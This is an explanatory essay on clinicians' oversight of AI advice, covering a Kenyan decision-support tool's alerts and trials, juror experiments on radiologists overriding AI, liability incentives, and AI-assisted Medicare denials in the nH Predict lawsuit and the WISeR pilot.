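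For the first month, the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's final rating of at least one part of the care was red. At the start it was 35–40% in both groups, though only one group could see the alerts. Technical faults kept some clinicians from seeing the alerts reliably, and others ignored them.

Penda fixed the faults and began a campaign in which respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers discussed real cases where an alert had improved care. Each clinician also received their left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

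The silent group makes this rate more informative than an ordinary override rate, because it shows how often visits end in red when nobody sees the warnings. The rate still doesn't show whether leaving an alert unresolved was a mistake. Korom and colleagues point out that a clinician with a high rate may be not seeing the alerts, not reading them or deliberately rejecting them. A ranking doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a correct override counts against the clinician. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates were leaving no visits in red, which is an odd target because some red alerts are wrong.

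Clinicians also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits in which at least one part was rated red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that the model was less likely to flag.

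**The two deaths.** Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the group with alerts and five in the silent group. Two concerned deaths:

- A young adult in the silent group had chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model had issued several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.
- An infant in the group with alerts had vomiting, fever and low oxygen. Several red alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

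Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable. The colour of the alerts is weak evidence for this, since nearly half of all visits started with a red one, but the AI's advice did address what was wrong with each patient. Penda's reviewers found no report in which the advice had caused harm. In three other reports it failed to prevent harm, for example by not suggesting an alternative to a medicine that was unsafe in early pregnancy. Such reports cover only problems that staff notice.

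### A trial measured in patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether the tool helps patients, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, including coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted, without knowing whether the patient's clinician had the tool.

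The same panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the notes written with AI Consult more highly. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But measured prescribing hardly changed. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the tool group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

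The trial found no statistically significant difference in treatment failure, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an uncertainty interval of 0.55 to 1.08. This means the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

**Why the rates and the ratio disagree.** The raw rates make the tool look slightly harmful, and the adjusted ratio makes it look helpful. Both can be correct calculations from the same data if the two groups of patients came from different clinics. Suppose there are just two clinics, one with sicker patients, and that the tool prevents a fifth of failures at each:

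| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Other clinic | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 30 of 2,500 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) | 110 of 5,000 (2.2%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients came from the clinic where failure is common. This is called Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis mostly compares patients within the same clinic, which removes the problem.

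The real trial had this kind of imbalance because the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The adjustment also allowed for differences between individual clinicians. Failure rates for each clinic and clinician would show where the reversal came from.

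The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not 14 separate pieces of evidence, because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

A benefit might not show up in the trial because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that checks notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

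The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, in nearly all the same clinics. If the new random assignment ignored the old one, perhaps half of the clinicians in the comparison group had recently worked with the tool and may have retained some of what they learned. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the best results in the 2025 study came after weeks of coaching and ranking. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven use may have weakened the effect on patients.

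### A thousand red alerts

The expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%.

The paper's flow diagram shows how the clinicians' responses varied with the quality of the advice:

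| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate (494) | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate (424) | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| **Response judged justified** | 180 of 195 | 86 of 573 | 18 of 232 |

At least 634 of the 716 responses that the panel found unjustified, or 89%, were under-reliance, meaning that the clinician ignored safe advice or used only part of it. Clinicians failed to follow safe advice in full 738 times, and the panel accepted no more than 104 of all the partial responses and rejections, which leaves at least 634.

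Over-reliance was much rarer, mainly because there was little bad advice to follow. Clinicians followed the unsafe advice at least partly in 25 of 42 cases. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice outright, compared with 22% of the safe advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they followed about a fifth of each in full. Like the physicians misled by planted errors in the Lahore trial, they did not reliably catch wrong recommendations.

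The 28% figure may understate how well the clinicians did. An alert can contain several suggestions. The anaemia alert had four: reconsider the diagnosis, look for the cause, consider further tests and include the anaemia in the treatment plan. A clinician who adds the diagnosis but doesn't order a test has partly followed the advice, and Agweyu and colleagues found that the panel rejected 85% of such responses. The patient may have been unable to afford the test, but the panel would not have known this unless the clinician wrote it down.

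The verdicts on the clinicians also look similar to the verdicts on the advice. Clinicians fully followed safe advice 180 times, and the panel judged full compliance justified in 180 cases. Clinicians rejected unsafe advice 17 times, and the panel judged 18 rejections justified. The diagram doesn't show whether these are the same cases, but the panel may have judged clinicians mainly by whether the AI was right.

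Patient outcomes also make the 716 unjustified responses look less alarming. If red alerts were about as common in the trial as at the end of the 2025 study, when roughly a third of visits started with one, around a quarter of all trial visits involved an unjustified response, yet treatment failed in about 2%. Two weeks is too short to reveal some kinds of harm, such as untreated anaemia, but many of these alerts can't have been as urgent as their colour implied.

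Even so, the 130 definitely safe recommendations that clinicians did not follow at all are hard to explain. The simplest way to learn more would be to ask clinicians for a reason when they leave a red alert unresolved, with choices such as "test unavailable", "already done" and "disagree". The answers would distinguish clinicians who knew something the AI did not from those who overlooked the alert. Giving a reason should take no more than one click, so that it does not discourage good overrides.

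An earlier review of the click-to-ask version seemed to show a more worrying pattern. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115. In 67 of those (58%), the advice ended up at least partly in the final notes. Clinicians acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time.

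Inertia could explain much of the gap between how often clinicians adopted bad advice and good advice, so the gap doesn't show that bad advice is more persuasive. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, for example where the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician "adopts" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas adopting good advice about a mistake requires a change, and clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of the visits. The red alerts in the later trial were objections to what the clinician had written, and clinicians followed the safe ones more often than the unsafe ones (78% against 60%, counting partial compliance).

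### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many warnings tend to stop paying attention to them, even the important ones. This is called *alert fatigue*. The three colours are meant to prevent it by reserving interruptions for the most serious problems, which works only if red is rare enough to stand out. Njeri's team sees five or six patients an hour. At the rates in the 2025 study, a clinician seeing that many would get a red pop-up for about two or three of them.

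Penda encountered the problem during development. Early versions showed red whenever part of the patient's history was missing, which was reasonable in principle but required far more detail than the clinics normally record. In another version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of notes the clinician was still writing, which produced another red alert. Penda removed that loop and relaxed the threshold for missing history. Some complaints persisted. One clinician reported red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

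According to Korom and colleagues' summary of older research on decision support, clinicians follow advice more often when it appears automatically and when the system avoids alert fatigue. AI Consult was built around both findings. Obong'o and colleagues describe the evidence on how sensitive alerts should be as mixed, and the Penda results don't settle the question. In the 2025 study, coaching halved the share of visits left in red while frequent pop-ups continued, so the number of alerts can't fully explain why clinicians ignore them. Researchers could test for alert fatigue more directly by checking whether clinicians dismiss more good advice late in a shift, or after a run of alerts that turned out to be trivial.

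## How jurors judge a radiologist who overrode the AI

Penda's software records the red alerts that clinicians leave unresolved. In the United States, a jury could see a record like that if a patient were harmed. Michael Bernstein, a radiology professor at Brown University, and colleagues tested how jurors might react to such a record in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

They asked 1,334 laypeople to judge a radiologist in an invented lawsuit. For 652 of them, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. For the other 682, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. Each person read one of five versions, chosen at random, and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's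 at fault?* gives the results:

| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overrode a correct AI flag, the share of participants who blamed the radiologist rose by 17 percentage points for the missed brain bleed and by 13 or 14 for the missed cancer. There was no clear reduction in blame when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. Each version had only about 130 participants, so gaps of six or seven points could easily be chance. The error rates made a clear difference only in the brain-bleed case.

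Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people often think of AI as "magic" and always right. An older observation by the radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, may also apply. Once somebody points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves, and it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it. AI flags the abnormality before the patient comes to harm, so the miss looks like an ignored warning. Some extra blame may be fair, because the radiologist had a reason to look again.

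The jurors' use of the error rates is harder to defend. In the version where the AI flagged the abnormality, they learned that half of its flags were false alarms, but an even chance of a brain bleed is still a strong reason for caution. In the version where the AI missed the abnormality, they learned that only 1% of the scans it cleared had one. The researchers think any reminder that AI is fallible makes jurors more forgiving. But jurors may also have reasoned that a scan must be hard to read if such a reliable AI got it wrong. Testing a much worse error rate could separate the two explanations, because it should help the radiologist as much only if the first is right.

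### Reading the scan twice

In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same group then tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read the brain-bleed case. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

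AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when the radiologist read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when the story did not involve AI.

The patient is no better off in the second version, because the radiologist missed the bleed in both readings. Jurors may have seen two readings as a sign of care, or they may have valued an opinion formed without the AI. Adding a third group, in which both readings came after the flag, would show which explanation is right. The independent first opinion is probably the part that helps patients, for the same reasons that applied to the physician-first order. The study also leaves open whether a double reading protects the radiologist when the AI misses the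 abnormality.

### Blame for following bad advice

Two experiments looked at the opposite risk, that a doctor follows the AI and the patient is harmed. In the scenarios from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a physician treating ovarian cancer consults the hospital's AI about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommends either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician accepts or rejects the advice. The patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

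Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test in 2023–24 with new American participants, German laypeople and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, rather than on juries. Sorting the average ratings by the treatment that the patient received makes the effect of the AI easier to see:

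| Treatment given | AI's advice | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overridden | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Overridden | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For the same treatment and the same harm, people always rated the physician higher for having followed the AI. Among Americans, the gap was 1.22 points for both treatments in 2020 and 0.42 points for both in 2023. It is unclear why the gap shrank, and the two surveys recruited people through different companies. Two of the four gaps among Germans could be due to chance.

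These results suggest that malpractice law would not deter doctors from following unusual AI advice, since rejecting it did not make the physician look clearly more reasonable. Some legal scholars had feared that the law would deter them, because courts favour standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice equivalent, but their test allowed for a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points. That margin is larger than the 0.71-point gap between Americans' ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice in 2023.

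Doctors seem to worry more about following AI than one would expect from these participants' judgments. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) brought up over-reliance, which could count as negligence. They may still be right to worry, because the physician in the experiments used an approved or established tool, and a patient's lawyer would have a stronger case if they could show that a doctor had accepted advice without checking it.

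### How blame changes the decision

In an example with invented numbers, a physician and an AI disagree about treatment in 100 cases, and the physician is right in 60. A wrong choice does the same harm whoever made it, but wrongly overriding the AI brings the physician three units of legal trouble on average, while wrongly deferring to it brings one.

| | Patients harmed | Legal cost to the physician |
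|---|---|---|
| Override every time | 40 | 120 |
| Defer every time | 60 | 60 |

Deferring halves the physician's legal cost and harms 20 more patients. More generally, if a wrong override costs *k* times as much as a wrong deference, overriding is the safer choice for the physician only when their chance of being right is above

*k*/(*k* + 1).

With *k* at 3, the threshold is 75%. Patients do better with an override whenever the chance that it is right is above 50%, so a cautious physician who is between 50% and 75% sure will defer when they shouldn't. If a double reading reduced *k* to 1.5, the threshold would fall to 60%.

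Even when *k* is 3, a physician who is 90% sure has a lower legal cost from overriding the AI than from following it, because so few of the overrides will harm anyone. Tobia and colleagues similarly argue that a high enough chance of harm should outweigh the legal protection of following the AI.

In radiology, wrongly accepting an AI flag usually leads to an unnecessary follow-up scan, while wrongly dismissing one can leave a cancer undetected. Few patients are likely to sue over an unnecessary scan. If the London screening panels' decisions had been real, then of the women whose flags they dismissed, only the small minority with cancer would have had much reason to sue.

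Some deference to the AI is good for patients, because a miss is worse than an extra scan. If a miss is 20 times as bad (another invented figure), a follow-up is worthwhile whenever the chance that the flag is right exceeds 1 in 21. But if a miss is 500 times as bad as an extra scan for the radiologist, the radiologist will order a follow-up whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 501. Follow-ups ordered when the chance is between those two thresholds do patients more harm than good. This is *defensive medicine*, which Bernstein worries about in Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

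Whether radiologists behave this way is less certain. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, three of them with results from a sham AI that was wrong on 12. The radiologists went along with 86.0% of the AI's false alarms when they believed its results would stay in the patient's file, and 80.5% when they believed the researchers would delete them. With five readers in the analysis and eight false alarms, the difference is about two decisions out of 40. Without AI, they called for a follow-up on 51.4% of the same images, so the wrong advice affected their decisions far more than the belief that it would be kept on file. But nobody in the study could be sued, and the fear of a record may be stronger in a hospital.

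Legal risk could also affect whether doctors consult an AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a model in which doctors use AI most when they expect it to agree with them. They avoid it in uncertain cases, where its advice would be most useful, because they might have to go against that advice.

### Recording a disagreement

Insurers generally tell doctors to write down their reasoning. In *AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), PICA advises doctors to record how they evaluated the AI's recommendation and whether they accepted, modified or rejected it when AI has influenced a decision. CRICO (2025), Harvard's malpractice insurer, says the record should also show when and how the doctor used the AI's advice.

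Ryan Shuirman, a lawyer in North Carolina, told Kusterbeck that he had recently seen many malpractice claims centred on a computer's reading of a scan or heart trace. If the doctor explained in the notes why the computer was wrong, the patient's lawyer can't easily argue that the doctor ignored a warning about the problem that killed the patient.

This advice is sensible, but it rests on professional experience. None of the juror experiments tested whether a written reason reduces blame. The result on double readings makes it plausible, since jurors were kinder to a radiologist who had visibly taken more care. A note that records only the disagreement might increase blame, because it would prove that the doctor saw the warning without explaining why they dismissed it.

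Some radiologists fear this. At a European congress session in March 2026, attendees asked whether a recorded disagreement with the AI could be used against them (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, replied that trends matter more than single cases. If a whole department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may be that radiologist. This is a good reason for a department to collect the data, but it does little to reassure a radiologist who is sued over a single scan.

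The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises practices to consider whether radiologists should report the AI's output and any disagreement with it, which some states may require. It recommends against storing AI output permanently unless a radiologist has incorporated it into the usual report. It also says practices may track how often radiologists override the AI, to find people who need training or models that perform badly.

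Deleting the AI's output might make radiologists slightly more willing to disagree with it, as in the chest X-ray study. But the hospital would then lose the information it needs to tell good overrides from bad ones. Keeping the output with a one-line reason for the override seems better. Lenders use recorded reasons in much the same way when staff depart from a credit score.

### What courts have decided

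In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that there are so far few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. The article describes an Alabama case over a patient's death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The tool's developer escaped liability because the software's licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That ruling concerns liability for the software and doesn't settle whether overriding a correct warning is negligent.

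Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so it could take years to learn how real juries judge these cases. Jurors' attitudes still matter because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. But the experiments are only a rough guide to verdicts, because participants read a short story and answered individually, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and have to deliberate.

The College's guidance could also come up in court, although its preamble says it does not set a legal standard of care. The preamble cites a 2013 ruling in which the Iowa Supreme Court accepted that an earlier College standard did not set one. It also cites a concurring opinion in a 2003 Arizona appeal that called such guidelines useful for determining the standard of care.

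If the developer is not liable, more of the blame may fall on the doctor. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a third of 199 mock jurors judging non-medical cases put some of the blame on an AI system. When they learned that it could not legally bear fault, they often moved that blame to the victim or to the person who had used the AI.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would protect physicians when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. Such a law would reduce physicians' liability for following wrong advice and, unless it also covered overrides, would make deference more attractive. In the invented example, if the law cut the liability for a wrong deference from one unit to 0.2 and left a wrong override at three, a physician would need to be about 94% sure the AI was wrong before overriding it became the safer choice.

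## American health insurance: the clinician's signature on a denial

American health insurers employ clinicians to decide whether to pay for other doctors' treatments. The patient's doctor requests the care, software assesses the request, and a clinician who has usually never met the patient reviews it before any denial. The disagreement is mostly between the software and the patient's doctor, and the reviewer who settles it works for the insurer, which saves money when it denies a request.

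Two disputes over this arrangement concern Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The government pays claims itself in Original Medicare, while in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to provide the cover. Those insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it.

### nH Predict and the Lokken lawsuit

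nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought in 2020. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. It then produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

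The plaintiffs are Medicare Advantage members who lost coverage for care after a hospital stay, or the estates of such members. They allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had projected, and that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections. Both allegations rest on reporting by the news site STAT. The plaintiffs also believe that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, which they describe as a 90% error rate.

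For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator who had to meet that target for every patient would have almost no discretion. If the target applied to the average across a caseload, the coordinator could keep one patient longer but would have to move others out sooner.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, and that medical directors, who are physicians working for the insurer, make them under Medicare's criteria. Both this and the allegation about targets could be true, because a medical director might sign every denial while a coordinator with a target to meet chooses which cases to send to the director, and when.

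Federal judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The case therefore depends more on who decided than on how accurate the software was. Relying on an accurate prediction that no physician had checked would still break the promise.

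In March 2026 a magistrate judge ruled on which documents UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) draws the line as follows:

| UnitedHealth must hand over | It may keep back |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
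| Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth does not use nH Predict |
| Pay, performance and discipline records of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Savings it expected on care after hospital | Its overall revenue and profits |
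| Names of the staff involved in ending cover for 300 patients | Names for the whole proposed class, which run into the thousands |

The order also required UnitedHealth to produce its internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict. All the required material was due by March 30, 2026. The order did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, leaving that for later in the case, and the allegations remain unproven.

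The pay and discipline records probably matter most, because they should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it. Comparing the predicted discharge date with the date cover ended for many patients would also help. The gap between the two dates should vary with the patient's recovery if medical directors assessed each patient afresh. If cover nearly always ended on the predicted day, either the software was very accurate or the review added little.

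The order cites a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase suggests that nH Predict raised denials, but naviHealth may also have introduced stricter policies. Rehabilitation and long-term hospitals would make a good comparison group, because a similar rise in denials there could not be due to nH Predict. The plaintiffs asked for the policies at those hospitals, but the court held that the policies were irrelevant.

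### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong. One in five of the wrongly denied patients appeals, but only one in 200 of the others does, because most of them can see that they would lose. That makes 40 appeals against wrong denials and four against correct ones. If the appeal body decides every case correctly, it reverses 91% of the denials it reviews, although only 20% of all denials were wrong.

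The same 44 appeals and 40 reversals could also come from an insurer that was wrong in 900 of the 1,000 cases, if the people who appealed were a fair sample. More generally, if a share *a* of denials go to appeal and a share *r* of those are reversed, the share of wrong denials can be anywhere between

*ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*).

In this example, the range is 4% to more than 99%, so we can learn almost nothing about unappealed denials from the reversal rate alone.

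Real appeals are rare too. *Where prior authorization stands*, from Becker's, summarises an analysis of 2025 data by KFF, a health policy research group. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of prior authorization requests, and 67% of appealed denials were overturned. The Lokken plaintiffs say about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their source covers Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance.

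A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, either. Home Health Line reports that in another Medicare review scheme, for home care, 51.6% of denied claims were overturned at the first level of appeal in 2024, most often because the provider had sent documents that were missing from the initial review. In such cases the denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available, though the patient still had to wait for an answer.

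Appeals also don't show how often the software is wrong, because they review the insurer's final decision, which a person may have changed, and approvals are not appealed. To find nH Predict's error rate, a researcher would need its prediction for each patient, including those who kept their coverage, and an independent judgement of how long each one needed care.

Appeals help the patients who file them but are a weak check on reviewers. If patients challenge one wrong denial in 20 and always win, the insurer still keeps the savings from the other 19. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth responds to successful appeals by immediately requesting updated medical records so that it can restart the process. An outside audit of randomly chosen denials would be more informative because it would include those that patients didn't appeal. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share of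 wrong denials to within about five percentage points.

### How a request moves through WISeR

The second dispute is over a pilot in Original Medicare, which has traditionally required prior authorization for very little. Since January 2026 the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model has applied it to 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. They include steroid injections in the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has assigned one technology company to each state. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the steps:

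1. A doctor or hospital sends the request to the company, or to Medicare's regional claims contractor, which forwards it.
2. The company checks that the patient and the service fall under the pilot. If they don't, or if key details are missing, it dismisses the request without considering medical need.
3. Software and clinicians compare the medical records with Medicare's existing coverage criteria.
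4. If the request meets the criteria, the company approves it, and the approval lasts 120 days.
5. If the company is inclined to refuse on medical grounds, a clinician must first review the request and confirm that it fails the criteria.

The company should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. If it refuses the request, the regional contractor denies any later claim for the service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

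Software can approve a request by itself but can't refuse one. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes automatic approval as the aim "wherever possible". The rule protects patients from automatic refusal, but it also means that the clinician mainly sees requests that already look likely to be refused. Nobody has to review a request that the software wrongly approves, as with the green tick in the Kenyan clinics. A reviewer who trusts the software too readily will err in one direction, by confirming refusals that should have been approvals.

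Innovaccer & Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), a presentation by the company that handles Ohio, describes tuning the company's AI "to find specific information across submitted charts". Finding information is a more modest task than predicting a discharge date, and the clinician can check the result against the chart. But if the software misses a note about earlier treatment, a hurried reviewer may conclude that the patient had no such treatment. This would be an omission error, like those made by Taib's mammogram readers.

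After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as many times as they like, with more evidence. As part of a resubmission, they can ask for a *peer-to-peer* discussion with a company clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition, and the company must then reach a decision within 24 hours. The reviewer is most likely to learn something that isn't in the software or the file during this discussion, but it happens only after the first refusal and only if the doctor has time for the call.

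The right of appeal comes even later, because a refused request is not yet a denied claim. The doctor must first give the patient written notice that Medicare may not pay, then provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim rejected. Few people are likely to do this for an expensive procedure, so appeals are an even weaker check here than in Medicare Advantage.

Doctors can also skip prior authorization and treat the patient first. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, again with a clinician involved. The guide exempts providers from most reviews if they submit at least ten requests and have 90% approved, though companies may set a lower threshold. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) uses 80% for Washington.

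### What the companies earn

The companies earn money from refusals. For each qualifying refusal, CMS takes the average Medicare spending on the service in that area and subtracts an amount to account for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. It pays the company 25% of the remainder, multiplied by a quality factor of 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score.

Take a service that costs Medicare $10,000, with a discount of 10% (both figures are invented). A refusal earns the company

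$10,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $2,250

with the best quality score and $2,025 with the worst. An approval earns nothing.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several features meant to discourage bad refusals. A company gets paid only once per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits, and it pays for handling the resubmissions. It loses the payment if it later approves the request or if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions, and can withhold payment or expel a company from the pilot.

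The first two deterrents look weak. If each refusal in the example costs the company an average of $150 in extra work, refusing is still more profitable than approving unless more than 93% of refusals are overturned. The quality factor is not much stronger. A company that falls from the top band to the middle one loses 5% of its payments, which it can recover by making a little over 5% more paid refusals. It would need about 11% more to make up for falling to the bottom band.

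Audits and the threat of expulsion therefore have to provide most of the deterrent. They may be enough, since an expelled company would lose years of income. A salaried clinician also may not share the company's interests. But the guide sets no minimum time for a clinician's review and no limits on clinicians' targets or bonuses, so it doesn't prevent a company from passing the pressure on to them.

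By contrast, the regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews from Medicare, whatever they decide, Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

### The released records

In March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for documents about the pilot, and in September it published about 1,000 pages. A status report among them showed that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days.

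A second release followed on October 27. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, present more than 800 further pages and argue for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. The pages include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson describes the main complaints:

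- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the rules.
- Innovaccer's online portal was still not working after an extended deadline, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

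Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a shortened launch schedule and said the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review.

Most of these failures concern paperwork and delay. They don't show that clinicians were rubber-stamping refusals or, as Hanson points out, that any patient lost necessary care. The letter to Virtix comes closest to addressing the quality of the decisions, but even a refusal rate above half could reflect missing documents in the early weeks. Delay can still harm patients. Ohio doctors wrote of patients crying in pain while they waited, and 16 Washington hospitals reported in an April survey that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

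EFF argues that a clinician's involvement means little without enough time and authority to override the software. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) contrasts this with CMS's standing position, which predates the October release. CMS states that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation not to pay, using standardised and evidence-based procedures. That statement covers who signs a refusal, but not how long they spend on it or how often they disagree with the software.

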